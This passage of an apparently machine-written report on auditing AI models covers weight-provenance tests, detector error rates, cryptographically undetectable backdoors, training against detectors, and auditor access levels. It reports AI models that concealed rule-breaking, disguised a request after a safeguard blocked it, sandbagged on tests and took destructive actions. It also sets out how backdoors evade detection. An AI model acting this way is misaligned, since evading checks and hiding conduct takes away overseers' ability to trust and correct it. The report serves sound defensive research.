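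This version also works on models with different architectures. It identified which layers of Llama 3.1 8B Meta had kept when it cut the model down to make Llama 3.2 3B. It still detected the relationship when Zhu and colleagues replaced any one of a model's 32 feed-forward blocks with a new block trained from scratch to imitate it. However, its result is no longer an exact p-value, although it behaved like one on 141 pairs of independent models. An attacker could presumably retrain many blocks at once, which Zhu and colleagues did not try.

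Neither version of the test shows which of two related models came first, or whether both descend from a third. If a developer trains a new model from scratch on another model's answers (distillation), the test correctly shows that the weights are independent. A company that objects to having its model's abilities copied this way would need other evidence.

### The Pangu and Qwen dispute

On 30 June 2025 the Chinese company Huawei released the weights of Pangu Pro MoE, a model with 72 billion weights. Four days later, a group calling itself HonestAGI posted a paper claiming that Huawei had built Pangu from Qwen-2.5 14B, a smaller model from Alibaba. Pangu is a mixture-of-experts model, in which each token passes through only some of many alternative feed-forward blocks. A developer can make one by copying blocks from an ordinary model and continuing the training, which is called "upcycling".

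*Intrinsic Fingerprint of LLMs* (Yoon, Chun and colleagues, 2025) uses the spread of the weights in each layer as evidence of where a model came from. Yoon and colleagues compute the standard deviation of the weights in each of a layer's four attention matrices. This gives four sequences per model, one for each type of matrix, which they rescale and correlate with those of another model. If the standard deviations in three layers are 0.02, 0.03 and 0.05 in one model and 0.04, 0.06 and 0.10 in another, the correlation is 1, because each value in the second model is twice the corresponding value in the first.

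The four correlations for Pangu and Qwen were 0.867, 0.928, 0.939 and 0.973, an average of 0.927. The feed-forward blocks had similar profiles too. Yoon and colleagues also showed that several models with a documented ancestor kept that ancestor's profile, including one that Alibaba made by upcycling.

Huawei's Noah's Ark Lab denied the claim the next day. The Star's *Huawei's AI lab denies that one of its Pangu models copied Alibaba's* (2025) quotes the lab's statement that the model was "not based on incremental training of other manufacturers' models". HonestAGI later deleted its analysis from the code-sharing site GitHub, though The Decoder found an archived copy. The accusers also pointed to a Qwen copyright notice in Huawei's published code, which zhangxinyue (2025) reported for TMTPost. Huawei replied that it had referenced other open-source code according to the related standards,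 as Yicai Global's *Huawei Refutes Plagiarism Accusations Against Pangu LLM* reports. Reusing code under an open licence is common and doesn't show that anyone reused the weights.

The correlation of 0.927 is weaker evidence than it seems. Yoon and colleagues found correlations between 0.3 and 0.7 for most pairs of models, whereas unrelated profiles would give correlations centred on zero. This is probably because the spread of the weights changes with depth in similar ways in many models. Some pairs within the Qwen family were around 0.9, which the paper treats as natural variation, and the match with Pangu is only slightly higher. The comparison covered 12 models, or 66 pairs, far too few to estimate how often independent models reach 0.927. The usual p-value for a correlation doesn't solve this, because it is calculated as if the layers were independent observations, and neighbouring layers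 tend to be alike.

The known descendants show that a profile survives further training, so the method may have a low miss rate. *Copyright Protection for Large Language Models* (2025), a survey, describes such profiles as difficult to remove. But the accusation depends on the false positive rate, and therefore on how distinctive a profile is. Like the KS statistic, a standard deviation ignores where each weight is in its matrix, and Zhu and colleagues' test gets its tiny p-values from this arrangement. Their second version can compare individual blocks in models of different designs, so it would have been a better way to look for copied blocks in Pangu. The correlation was a good reason to investigate Huawei's model, but it doesn't establish that Huawei copied Qwen.

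### What descent can settle

Zhu and colleagues mention enforcing licences as one use of their test. Some open-weight models come with conditions on how people may use or redistribute them and their descendants. A tiny p-value can refute a developer's claim to have trained a model from scratch, but it may not show whose licence applies, since both models could descend from a third. An auditor would need release dates and training records to determine that.

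Knowing a model's descendants also helps trace defects. If an auditor finds a backdoor in a popular base model, its descendants are the obvious models to check next, including those whose uploaders never named the base. Fine-tuning can weaken or remove the backdoor, so each descendant still needs its own test. Knowing the base model helps with that test too, because Khilar's method and WeightWatch both subtract the base model's weights. An independence test can confirm that the auditor is subtracting the right ones.

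A shared origin is not evidence that a model is safe. The test would give a very small p-value for a harmless base model and a backdoored fine-tune of it, and also for a defective model and its repaired successor.

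## From a measurement to a decision to permit or restrict

A weight measurement can settle whether to permit or restrict a model only if it tracks the harm in question, the auditor knows its error rates on similar models, and someone set the threshold before seeing the result.

Most weight measurements track something that tends to accompany harm. The original version of TRACE, for example, tracked harmful training examples but tended to score models with a toxic backdoor below clean ones. A regulator who used it as a general test of harmfulness would have been more likely to approve the backdoored models than the clean ones. Error rates measured on one model also may not hold for another, as Lelle found on moving to a larger Qwen model.

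Fixing the threshold in advance matters because the people who apply it often have an interest in the result. Suppose a provider's new model scores 0.74 on a test where 0.70 had seemed a sensible limit. The provider can easily find reasons, some perhaps valid, to prefer a limit of 0.75. If it had published the limit beforehand, it would have to argue openly for an exception. An auditor who hopes to find a problem may be tempted to run many measurements and rely on any that flags the model. If 20 independent measurements each have a false positive rate of 2%, the chance that at least one flags a sound model is 1 − 0.98²⁰, or about 33%.

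### Illustration: screening 100,000 adapters

Suppose a hub holds 100,000 adapters, of which 500 are bad, and its weight screen has a miss rate of 5% and a false positive rate of 2%. The screen catches 475 of the bad adapters but also flags 1,990 of the 99,500 sound ones. Only about 19% of the 2,465 flagged adapters are bad.

In general, if b is the share of bad files, m the miss rate and f the false positive rate, the share of flags that are right is

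b(1 − m) / [b(1 − m) + (1 − b)f].

The share of bad files, known as the base rate, affects this as much as the quality of the detector does:

| Bad adapters among 100,000 | Bad adapters flagged | Sound adapters flagged | Share of flags that are right |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 95 | 1,998 | 5% |
| 500 | 475 | 1,990 | 19% |
| 5,000 | 4,750 | 1,900 | 71% |

The base rates in this illustration are invented, and a real hub would have to guess its own. The error rates are close to those of the spectral detector in *Weight space Detection of Backdoors in LoRA Adapters*, but the paper's test of that detector was too small to rule out a false positive rate of 10%. At that rate, the hub would flag 9,950 sound adapters, and fewer than 5% of its flags would be correct.

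If the hub removed every flagged file, it would remove about four sound files for each bad one. But the flags are useful for deciding what to examine next, because they narrow 100,000 files down to 2,465 that include 95% of the bad ones. If the hub ran another test with the same error rates on the flagged files, and the two tests made their mistakes independently, 451 bad files and about 40 sound ones would fail both, so about 92% of the files that failed both would be bad. Assuming independence is optimistic, though, because an unusual but harmless training recipe might set off both tests.

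### Illustration: approving one frontier model

A provider deciding whether to release a single frontier model, one of the most capable of its time, can't average its mistakes over thousands of files. It needs to know how likely the detector is to miss a problem in this model. Suppose the detector was tried on 56 models with known hidden behaviours, the number in AuditBench, and missed none. If its true miss rate is p, the probability of such a perfect result is

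(1 − p)⁵⁶.

A detector that misses about 5.2% of bad models would still have a 5% chance of a perfect score on this test. A perfect score therefore lets the provider conclude, at 95% confidence, only that the miss rate on similar models is below about 5.2%. To lower that limit to 1%, the provider would need to test the detector on 299 bad models without a miss, and for 0.1% it would need about 3,000.

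Even 5% is optimistic, because AuditBench's 56 models have only 14 distinct behaviours among them. If a detector tends to succeed or fail on all the models with the same behaviour, the test is closer to one with 14 models, and the limit rises to 19%. The methods that *Auditing LLMs for Hidden Behaviors using Model Diffing* tested on these models were also far from perfect.

The calculation applies only to models similar to the test models. AuditBench's models are narrow fine-tunes, whereas the main worry about a frontier model is an unintended tendency that may have developed over months of varied training. Adding more models of the AuditBench type would tighten the statistical limit, but it would not make the test models any more similar to a frontier model.

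### Backdoors that no efficient test can find

These calculations assume that the detector catches at least some bad models. *Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models* (Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues, 2022) proves that, for certain kinds of network, an attacker can prevent this. In the paper's example, a bank pays an outside company to train a loan-approval model. The company keeps a secret key that lets it alter any application slightly, perhaps in the last digits of the amount, so that the model approves it. The bank tests the model on ordinary applications and finds it accurate.

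Training involves random choices, so an honest company and a dishonest one could each produce many different models from the same data. In the proofs, a backdoor is undetectable if no efficient algorithm can do noticeably better than chance at telling which company made a given model. An algorithm is efficient if its running time grows no faster than some fixed power of the model's size. For black-box undetectability, the algorithm can only send the model inputs and read its outputs. White-box undetectability is much stronger, because it must hold even when the algorithm also has the weights, the architecture and the training data.

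The black-box construction works on any classifier and uses digital signatures, which providers also use to sign model files. The attacker adds a component that treats one part of every input as a message and another part as its signature. If the signature is valid, the component overrides the model's answer. Nobody can feasibly produce a valid signature without the secret key, provided that one-way functions exist, meaning functions that are easy to compute but hard to reverse. Much of cryptography already depends on this assumption.

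Access to the weights helps only partly against this backdoor. Goldwasser and colleagues don't try to hide the component that checks signatures, so an auditor who reads the weights might recognise it. Even then, the auditor couldn't find an input that triggers the backdoor, and would have to persuade others that the model is dangerous without showing it do anything wrong.

The white-box constructions cover two kinds of network, each with a single hidden layer. In one of them, every hidden unit computes

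cos(2π(g·x + b)),

where x is the input. The training algorithm draws the numbers in g and b at random and leaves them fixed. It learns only how much weight to give each unit, and the sign of the weighted sum is the model's answer. The attacker draws each g so that adding the secret key to any input changes g·x by almost exactly a whole number plus one half, which reverses the sign of the cosine. For instance, if g·x + b is 0.1, the unit's output is 0.81, and if the key raises it to 3.6, the output is −0.81. Every unit reverses at once, so the answer does too.

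The attacker tampers only with the random numbers. Even if the company proved to the bank that it had run the agreed algorithm on the agreed data, the model could contain the backdoor. Telling the attacker's numbers from honest ones would require solving lattice problems that cryptographers believe to be intractable, even for quantum computers. This rules out SVD statistics, trained classifiers and any other efficient method, including those nobody has invented yet. (The other construction uses ReLU units, which pass on positive numbers and turn negative ones into zero, and it depends on a different hardness assumption.)

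These networks are very different from a language model, in which training adjusts every layer. The cosine construction also has a weakness. Bogdanov, Rosen and Vafa (2026) point out in *Statistically Undetectable Backdoors in Deep Neural Networks* that someone without the key can efficiently find input changes that work even better than the attacker's, so the key gives its owner no special power.

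Their own construction lets the key's owner make a large change to any input while the output stays almost the same, which could hide something the network is supposed to detect. It works in networks with many layers, provided that the first layer is a fixed random matrix that compresses the input, the later layers neither magnify nor shrink differences too much, and the inputs are whole numbers in a limited range. If the first layer turns n numbers into m, the rate at which a test flags backdoored models can exceed the rate at which it flags honest ones by at most roughly √(m/n), even if the test has unlimited computing power. Ignoring constants and logarithmic factors, that is 10 percentage points when the layer compresses its input a hundredfold.

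Bogdanov and colleagues also describe earlier work that extends white-box undetectability to some language models through obfuscation, which makes a program unreadable without changing what it does. This method is far too inefficient to use in practice, and it requires even the honest models to contain obfuscated circuits.

Attackers who can only poison the training data have much less freedom. *Poisoning-Based Backdoors Are Not Cryptographic* (Kaneko, 2026) considers attackers who use a secret rule to decide which inputs are triggers, and who can convey that rule to the model only through the labels on training examples. If training installs the rule, then training is an efficient way to learn it from labelled examples. A defender with as many labelled examples as the attacker used could therefore recover the rule by running the same procedure. If the rule is too hard for anyone to learn,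 the model can't learn it either, and the backdoor won't work.

Kaneko tested this on four language models with 7 to 9 billion weights. The attacker's and defender's success rose together when the attacker's key was a single secret position, but both stayed at chance when the key made the rule cryptographically hard to learn.

This is good news about one kind of attacker, but it doesn't guarantee that a weight audit will work. The defender needs labelled examples of triggers, which an auditor facing an unknown backdoor doesn't have. The theorem is also about reconstructing the rule, not detecting that a backdoor exists. It doesn't cover attackers who can choose the random numbers or write the weights directly, as a dishonest provider can. So a regulator who suspects the provider has less reason to rely on a clean weight measurement than a provider worried about poisoned web data does.

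### Removing a backdoor without finding it

A client who can't rule out a backdoor may still be able to disable it, for example by controlling how the model is trained. The client could require a cryptographic proof that the company ran the agreed training, and either supply the random numbers used in training or have several parties generate them jointly. Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues note that producing the proof takes considerably more work than the training, and that this approach suits a client who only needs computing power. If the client is also paying for the company's expertise, there may be no agreed procedure to verify.

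A client could also try to disrupt the backdoor by training the model a little further, but an attacker can protect a signature backdoor against this. Any network can be converted into one of similar size, with one extra layer, that gives the same answers and doesn't change under gradient descent, the standard training method. Whether white-box backdoors can be made equally durable was an open question in 2022.

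A third approach is to run the model on several copies of the input, each with different random noise added, and average the answers, so that a tiny change to the input no longer matters. This works if the attacker's changes are smaller than the noise. An attacker who knows how much noise to expect can make larger changes, and adding enough noise to stop those may ruin the model's answers to ordinary inputs.

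Goldwasser, Shafer and colleagues (2024), in *Oblivious Defense in ML Models*, compare a better defence to washing one's hands, which removes germs without anyone having to see them. Their simplest example is a program that adds and subtracts numbers modulo n (keeping only the remainder after division by n) but gives wrong answers on a random 15% of inputs. To compute x + y, the user picks a random number u and asks the program for x + u, then y − u, then the sum of the two results. Modulo 10, with x = 7, y = 5 and u = 4, the answers are 1, 1 and 2, and 2 is the correct remainder for 12. The chance that any of the three steps goes wrong is at most 45%, so the most common answer over many different values of u is almost certainly right.

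The same idea can clean up a backdoored model without access to its weights, because the attacker can't predict which random inputs the defender will use. But it works only when the correct answers to different inputs are related by a pattern, as they are in addition. The proofs cover tasks whose correct answers are close to a linear function, a polynomial, or certain simple functions of yes-or-no inputs. Nobody knows of such a pattern for good answers to arbitrary questions.

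More general defences are also limited. *Backdoor defense, learnability and obfuscation* (2024) proves that, for a defender with limited computing power, defending against a backdoor with a randomly chosen trigger is strictly easier than learning the model's task from scratch, but still impossible for classes of functions rich enough to support obfuscation.

### Training against the detector

A developer doesn't need cryptography to make a detector useless. Suppose a detector gives each model a suspicion score s, and a developer trains the model to minimise

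ordinary training loss + λs,

where λ sets how much the score matters. Training will reduce s in whatever way costs the least. It might remove the bad behaviour, or it might only change the feature of the weights that the detector measures. Khilar's evasive backdoors, which escaped the detector and still worked, show the second outcome.

A well-meaning provider can end up in much the same position by using the detector to choose between models. Suppose a detector misses 5% of bad models, and a provider whose training recipe always produces a bad model keeps retraining until a version passes. If the versions are independent, the chance that at least one of 20 passes is 1 − 0.95²⁰, or 64%. That assumption is pessimistic, since models from the same recipe probably have much in common. An auditor who sees only the version that passed would think the detector had a 5% chance of missing the problem.

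The obvious precaution is to keep some detectors out of training and selection, preferably by having an outside auditor hold them. But each time the auditor rejects a model and the provider tries again, the provider learns something about those detectors. The audit report should therefore include the number of attempts along with the final score.

Optimisation pressure can also be a reason to look inside models. In the discussion under *Interpretability Will Not Reliably Find Deceptive AI*, a 2025 post by Neel Nanda, one commenter argues that companies work hard to make their models sound friendly, so a model's answers about its own goals may be less trustworthy than its internal workings. That seems right as long as developers don't also train on the internal evidence. Another participant replies that research on AI control, which seeks ways to use a model safely even if it is working against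 its operators, usually assumes that all such tests fail and relies on limiting what the model can do.

### Interpretability as a test for release

In *The Urgency of Interpretability* (2025), Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, describes a long-term goal of giving models a "brain scan" that would have a high probability of finding problems such as a tendency to lie or seek power. Developers would scan a model to diagnose a problem, treat it, and then scan the model again to check whether the treatment had worked, much as doctors use MRI. Amodei expects these scans to be a key part of how developers test and deploy the most capable models.

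Part of Amodei's evidence is an exercise in which one team at Anthropic planted a flaw in a model and several others tried to find it. Multiple teams succeeded, some with help from interpretability tools. Anthropic aims for interpretability to detect most model problems reliably by 2027, although Amodei himself bets on a dependable scan within five to ten years. He opposes mandating such scans for now, because it isn't clear what a law should require companies to do. A regulator would need a defined measurement and a threshold, and neither exists yet for the brain scan.

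Nanda once held a similar view but now doubts that current research will produce highly reliable ways to evaluate or monitor superintelligent systems, through interpretability or any other method. He doesn't think the problems of interpretability are easier to solve than those of black-box testing. Interpretability tools introduce their own errors, and someone who finds no sign of deception can't easily tell whether they have missed it. His rough standard for high reliability is a 99.9% chance of stopping a catastrophe. If that were a detection rate, demonstrating it would require testing about 3,000 suitable models without a miss.

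Commenters on the post debate how much of a model an auditor would have to understand. One suggests that anyone who understood 99.9% of a model could run only that part, and so remove any deception in the rest without finding it. Someone points out in reply that existing explanations account for no more than 20% to 50% of even the tiny parts of models that they try to explain. Goodfire's neuron descriptions have since done better by one measure, but they are still far from 99.9%. Another commenter worries that an apparently complete explanation could miss unwanted behaviour in the fine details.

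Nanda proposes instead treating interpretability as one of several layers of defence. A provider could include it in a safety case, which is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a particular use. The value of this layer depends on whether its errors differ from those of the others. If behavioural tests miss 20% of bad models and a weight measurement misses 10%, together they miss 2% if their errors are independent. If the behavioural tests also miss every model that the weight measurement misses, together they miss 10%. Weight measurements are promising because a model can't improve its results by behaving better when it recognises a test. But nobody seems to have measured how far their errors overlap with those of behavioural tests on realistic models.

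The evidence best supports basing approvals on methods that can be tested on concrete tasks. In *Our Pivot To Pragmatic Interpretability* (2025), Nanda explains that his team at Google DeepMind has given up trying to reverse-engineer whole models and now works on methods it can check in this way. An auditor can estimate the error rates of such methods, which makes them more useful for approvals than a promise of complete understanding.

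### Why findings and clean results count differently

With some qualifications, a confirmed finding can justify restricting a model, but a clean result can't by itself justify approving it. One working trigger proves that a model has a backdoor, whereas a search that finds nothing may have looked in the wrong place.

A flag from a weight screen still needs to be confirmed, because it may be wrong, as 81% of the flags were in the adapter illustration. An auditor would normally have to confirm it by making the original model misbehave, for example by adding a recovered trigger word to ordinary prompts. This isn't always possible, for example with signature backdoors, and other people may be hard to convince without such a demonstration. In the discussion of Nanda's post, one researcher doubts that internal evidence alone would persuade others that a model is deceptive.

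An unconfirmed flag can still justify a temporary hold. If p is the probability that the model is bad, restricting it is worthwhile when p times the harm avoided is greater than (1 − p) times the loss from restricting a sound model. With p at 19%, the harm avoided has to be at least 4.2 times that loss. Delaying a new adapter for a day while a hub runs more tests will often meet this condition. Permanently banning the uploader is much harder to justify, especially since a real weakness may be accidental.

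A clean result is some evidence that a model is safe, and the strength of that evidence depends on the test's miss rate. Suppose an assessor thinks there is a 10% chance that a model has a hidden dangerous behaviour, and a test with a 2% false positive rate finds nothing. If the test misses 5% of such behaviours, the probability falls to 0.6%. If it misses half of them, the probability falls only to 5.4%. If the developer has trained against the test until models with the behaviour pass as often as models without it, the probability stays at 10%.

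A clean screen may be enough for low-stakes uses. In the adapter illustration, only 25 of the 97,535 unflagged files are bad, or about one in 3,900, and hubs already publish most files without this kind of check. For a very small network, a mathematical proof can justify approval on its own. For a frontier model, a single miss could be catastrophic and the miss rate is largely unknown. A provider can use a clean weight measurement to support the case for releasing such a model, but most of the support has to come from other evidence.

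### Release decisions that used internal evidence

Providers have started to include evidence from a model's internals in system cards, the documents in which they report the model's tests and their decisions about releasing it. The clearest public examples come from Anthropic and rely on activations.

Evaluation awareness is a model's recognition that someone is testing it. A model that behaves well only because it recognises a test could pass every behavioural check. Nanda cites Anthropic's 2025 work on this in Claude Sonnet, where the most effective method was a simple form of activation steering, which changes a model's activations in a chosen direction while it runs. The 2026 system card for Claude Opus 4.6 listed several methods that Anthropic had tried in its alignment assessment, including sparse autoencoder features and activation oracles, which are language models trained to answer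 questions about another model's activations.

The internal evidence about Claude Mythos Preview, also from 2026, was more troubling. Early versions occasionally broke rules and tried to hide it. After a safeguard blocked one version from starting a process with extra permissions, that version disguised the request and tried again. The *Claude Mythos Preview System Card* reports that features associated with concealment and strategic manipulation were active during such episodes, even when the model's written reasoning left its intentions unclear. *White-Box Interpretability*, a summary of that part of the card, describes an automatic system that flagged training transcripts with unusually strong activations of selected features. In one transcript, a feature for guilt and shame was active while the model proposed emptying files instead of deleting them.

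Anthropic decided not to make Mythos Preview generally available and offered it only to selected partners for defensive cybersecurity work. Anthropic attributes this decision to the large increase in the model's capabilities, rather than to evidence from the model's internals. The summary *Overview* specifies that cybersecurity capabilities drove the decision. Evidence from the model's internals may have had more influence on an earlier step. The summary *Section 4a* reports that Anthropic introduced a 24-hour period of alignment testing before its own staff could use the model in agentic tools, and that the team involved included interpretability researchers.

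Internal evidence can also raise a concern without preventing a release. All Things How describes such a case in a later system card, apparently the one for Claude Opus 4.7. When researchers suppressed the model's internal representations of being tested, deceptive behaviour increased more than in earlier models. Anthropic acknowledged that it had not fully resolved this before release. In the Mythos 5 card, Anthropic also reports that the model sometimes takes reckless or destructive actions to achieve a user's goals, and that interpretability analyses indicate it is aware at the time that these actions are transgressive.

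None of these examples involves a weight measurement that could flag a model file without running the model. One likely reason is that a provider investigating an incident wants to know what the model was computing at the time, which only activations can show. Providers also know who trained their models and on what data, so they have less need than a model hub to screen for backdoors planted by strangers.

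The Opus 4.7 case also shows why it matters to set a threshold in advance. Anthropic had Mythos Preview review a near-final draft of the alignment section, and the review noted that the assessment was put together under time pressure and left open questions about evaluation awareness. If there had been a published limit on how much deception could rise in that test, Anthropic would have had to show that the model met it, delay the release, or explain why it was making an exception.

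## How much access each measurement needs, and how it can be given safely

Anthropic produced the internal evidence in its system cards by examining its own models. An outside auditor has to ask for access, and a provider has good reason to hesitate, since anyone who copies a closed model's weights has a working copy of the model. The access an auditor needs varies a great deal between measurements. Checking a hash requires no model file, while comparing a suspect model with a harmless twin requires the weights, the base model, the training recipe and some of the training data.

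| Measurement | Model files needed | Other requirements |
|---|---|---|
| Checking that a model is the audited one | None, only the hash of its files | The hash published with the audit |
| Screening an adapter for backdoors (spectral detector, PEFTGuard) | The adapter | Labelled clean and poisoned adapters for calibration |
| Testing from the order of the neurons whether two models share an origin | Full weights of both models | None |
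| Describing what neurons respond to | Full weights | The ability to run the model on varied text |
| Finding trigger words with Khilar's method | Full weights and the base model | About five harmless fine-tunes of the base model |
| Scoring an update for harmful training (TRACE) | Full weights and the base model | Reference fine-tunes of the base model |
| Questioning a model reduced to its strongest direction of change | Full weights and the base model | The ability to run the altered model |
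| Flagging unusual activations with WeightWatch | Full weights and the base model | The ability to run the model on ordinary traffic |
| Comparing a model's drift with that of a harmless twin | Full weights and the base model | The training recipe, clean training data and the ability to train |
| Comparing drift after equal numbers of training steps | Intermediate checkpoints as well | The same as for the twin |

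The most common extra requirement is the base model, unless the change comes as a LoRA adapter. Anyone can download the base of an open-weight fine-tune, but the base of a closed model exists only on the provider's servers, and permission to examine the finished model may not cover the base. Casper and colleagues mention old and new versions of the weights under outside-the-box access, along with training data and hyperparameters (settings such as the learning rate). An auditor with full white-box access to one checkpoint might therefore still be unable to compute the weight change, ΔW.

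### Levels of access

Casper and colleagues also match audit techniques to their categories of access. Black-box access is enough for test questions and hand-written attacks. Gradient-based attacks, fine-tuning and studying a model's internal mechanisms require white-box or de facto white-box access. Of the techniques they list, only copying the parameters requires white-box access in the strict sense. None of the measurements in the table above requires taking a copy away, so an auditor could in principle make all of them with de facto access, in which the weights stay where they are.

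Charnock and colleagues combine access to the model with information and time, and propose three levels for tests of dangerous capabilities:

| Level | Access to the model | Information | Time | When it might suit a release |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AL1 | Queries, including to versions without safety training, and the model's written reasoning | An outline of the training data, the system prompt, a list of safeguards | At least 20 business days | A minor update, or a new model with low systemic risk |
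| AL2 | Also token probabilities, control over sampling, and fine-tuning on the evaluator's data | Also detailed evaluation methods and deployment settings | At least 20 business days | A significant jump in capabilities |
| AL3 | Also activations, gradients, and fine-tuning with the evaluator's own training objective | Also the composition of the training data and full internal reports | More than 20 business days | A step change in capabilities, a release that depends on the evaluation, or cases where privacy tools can support this access |

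Charnock and colleagues think companies could already offer AL2. They describe AL3 as experimental because, as of January 2026, no outside evaluator had piloted white-box access on a closed model. Time was also a problem, since two outside evaluators of Claude Sonnet 4.5 had less than a week.

These levels fit weight audits imperfectly. Charnock and colleagues define white-box access as full access to the system, but for AL3 they list only activations, gradients and token scores, not weights. AL1 includes checkpoints from different points in training, but only for evaluators to query. An agreement that grants "AL3" should therefore say whether the auditor may compute on the audited model's weights and on the base model's weights.

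The advice to use AL1 for minor updates also makes more sense for evaluating capabilities than for detecting tampering. A small fine-tune can install a backdoor without making the model more capable. Small fine-tunes are also the easiest updates to check with a weight measurement, because there is only a small change to examine.

### Evidence that deeper access finds more

Casper and colleagues give an example of what inside access could add. Suppose an auditor suspects that a model panders to users' political views. With prompts alone, the auditor can only collect more and more examples in which it doesn't. If no classifier could tell from the model's internal values whether a user had claimed to be liberal or conservative, that would be stronger evidence, because the model can't adapt to something it doesn't represent. (The auditor might also have trained a poor classifier, so this would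 fall short of proof.)

The experimental evidence is more mixed. In Anthropic's 2025 auditing game, teams investigated a model with a hidden objective of reward hacking (getting high scores in training without doing what the developers wanted). According to *AuditBench*, three of the four teams found the objective. Four teams are too few to show how much the weights helped, especially since different kinds of access tend to be given together. If a team has neither the weights nor the training data, its failure could be due to the lack of either.

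AuditBench replaced the human teams with a language model, Claude Haiku 4.5, so that the game could be repeated many times. In each attempt, this investigator questioned one of the 56 models until it had written 25,000 tokens, then listed ten possible hidden behaviours. It succeeded if one of them was right. It made 16 attempts on each model with each of 13 sets of tools.

With ordinary chat alone, it succeeded 35.5% of the time. The best tool raised this to 58.0% and needed only black-box access. In this tool, a second language model wrote many varied openings, and the audited model continued them as raw text, without the usual chat format. Two similar tools also exceeded 50%. One started the audited model's answer, and the other had the model write the user's next message.

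Tools that read or changed activations helped less. They raised the average success rate from 40.2% to 46.9% on models trained on documents and given the milder form of training against confessing, but lowered it by about 4 percentage points on models given the stronger form. Steering models towards honesty was the most harmful, with a success rate of 22.3%, because the steered models often produced confessions to faults they didn't have, and the investigator followed these false leads.

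The investigator was part of the problem. One model cheated on impossible programming problems by writing the expected test answers into its code. Sparse autoencoder features pointed to the format of competitive programming problems, but the investigator missed the behaviour because it asked only general questions about puzzles and coding. A more capable investigator might get more from the same access.

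AuditBench's tools don't include a weight measurement. On the same models, the weight-based method in *Auditing LLMs for Hidden Behaviors using Model Diffing* did no better than its companion method, which needs only token scores. This suggests that an auditor who can't get the weights should at least ask for unusual query access, such as raw text completion and token scores, which a provider can grant at much less risk than sharing the weights.

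The UK AI Security Institute and its partners tested auditors against a red team in a game described in *Auditing Games for Sandbagging* (Taylor, Black and colleagues, 2025). A model is sandbagging when it conceals its abilities during tests. The red team prepared five models. Two did worse on certain tests unless the prompt contained a password, and three performed normally. The red team could also give any of the models odd habits, such as overusing double negatives, to confuse the auditors.

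The auditors, called the blue team, spent up to 160 person-hours reading transcripts, trying prompts and applying probes, which are simple classifiers trained on activations. They classified one of the five models correctly, wrongly flagging all three honest models and missing one of the two sandbaggers. Black-box methods failed because the red team had trained the sandbaggers to imitate a model that really was weaker. The probes correctly indicated deception in one sandbagger, but the odd habits also triggered them.

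In a second phase, the blue team had another 80 hours and could fine-tune the models. Training on a single correct answer to a test question restored the sandbaggers' full performance, which revealed the sandbagger the team had missed. But it also improved some of the honest models, and the team still classified only two of the five models correctly. Taylor and colleagues therefore recommend this kind of training to remove possible sandbagging, but consider detection unsolved. Removal may be enough for someone who needs to know the worst a model can do.

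The useful access in this game was permission to train the model. Casper and colleagues class this as white-box access, while Charnock and colleagues class it as grey-box and place it in AL2. The techniques that Taylor and colleagues list don't include measuring ΔW, so the game doesn't show whether a weight measurement would have exposed the password. Ten models across the practice and final games, and a single blue team, are also too few to provide reliable error rates.

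### A case where queries were enough

Access to weights usually gives an auditor two things at once: the numbers themselves and the chance to run calculations on the model. Liu and Yang (2026), in *Computation, not weight access*, tested the two separately. They trained networks with between 105 and 38,401 weights to predict deaths among simulated patients with a type of brain haemorrhage, and planted an unexpected relationship in most of them. In one version, a made-up laboratory value had no effect up to 6, and above that each extra unit raised the log-odds of death by 0.9. (Log-odds are the logarithm of the probability of death divided by the probability of survival.)

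An auditor can find this relationship by querying the network. If the network has learned it exactly, raising the value from 1 to 5 doesn't change the log-odds, and raising it from 5 to 9 adds 0.9 × 3 = 2.7 to them.

When GPT-6 Astra had the weights in its prompt but no tools, it found the planted relationship in all 12 runs on networks with 353 weights. On networks with 3,457 weights, it found a planted threshold in all three runs but a planted interaction between two laboratory values in only one of three. When it could run code, it found the relationship in all 39 runs on networks that had one, even the largest, and raised no false alarms in 21 runs on networks with nothing planted. In 18 of these 60 runs, the code could request only the network's predictions, and Astra did just as well.

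The same was true when Liu and Yang trained a network on records that missed some deaths among women farmers over 65. Astra identified this group in all six runs with code, three of which had no access to the weights. The one false alarm on an unbiased network came from a run that had access to the weights.

Repairing a network does require its weights, and Astra did worse at this. Liu and Yang asked it to raise the group's log-odds by 1.6 and leave other patients' unchanged. With code, it raised the group's by about 1.5 but also shifted other patients' by about 0.2 on average. A script that ran in 0.2 seconds did slightly better.

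Queries probably worked so well because these networks had at most 20 inputs, each with a known range, and their predictions changed smoothly. Twenty inputs form 190 pairs, so an auditor can test every combination of ten values per input in each pair with only 19,000 queries. When an auditor searches for a hidden phrase in a language model, however, changing one token at a time may have no visible effect until the whole phrase is right.

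*From Transparency to Accountability and Back* (2024) argues that every audit should have at least black-box access, because this access shows how the system would behave and carries fewer risks than deeper access. That minimum may be enough for a clinical model with a few dozen inputs and an honest developer. The case for weight access is strongest when the behaviour could depend on an input that nobody would think to try, though even the weights may not reveal it.

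### Running the auditor's code on the provider's machines

An auditor who wants a few numbers computed from the weights doesn't need to see the weights. OpenMined, which develops software for studying private data, describes a procedure for this in *How to audit an AI model owned by someone else (part 1)*. The provider first gives the auditor fake versions of the model and data. The auditor writes code that works on these and sends it to the provider. If the provider approves the code, it runs the code on the real model and releases the answer.

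Many weight measurements suit this arrangement because their results are small. TRACE, for example, gives a single score between 0 and 1, which reveals almost nothing about how the model works. But in a model that represents each token with 4,096 numbers, WeightWatch's 1,280 directions would contain about 5.2 million numbers describing the main changes from fine-tuning. A provider might refuse to release these but agree to keep them on its own servers and report only the flags.

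The computation is practical for a frontier model. A full SVD of a square matrix with n rows takes about 21n³ operations. If a model with a trillion weights consisted entirely of square matrices with 12,288 rows, the size in GPT-3, it would have about 6,600 of them, and decomposing them would take about 2.6 × 10¹⁷ operations. A processor that performs 10¹³ operations per second would need around seven hours. It could load one matrix at a time, so it wouldn't need enough memory for the whole model.

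Methods that compare a model with reference models cost far more. TRACE needs at least four references in each of three groups to work well, so it requires at least a dozen fine-tuning runs on the frontier base model. For other methods, the main expense would probably be the time the provider's staff spend reading the code and checking that the answer doesn't reveal more than they intended.

The auditor has to trust the provider to run the right code on the right weights and to report the true result. Adding a hash calculation to the code doesn't help, because a dishonest provider can return the expected hash without computing it. The provider also sees the auditor's method and could train future models to pass the audit. Bucknall, Trager and Osborne (2025), in *Ensuring mutual privacy is necessary for effective external evaluation*, argue that current and proposed practices don't protect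 either side's privacy well enough, and that the evaluator's privacy has received especially little attention.

### Interfaces that return internal values

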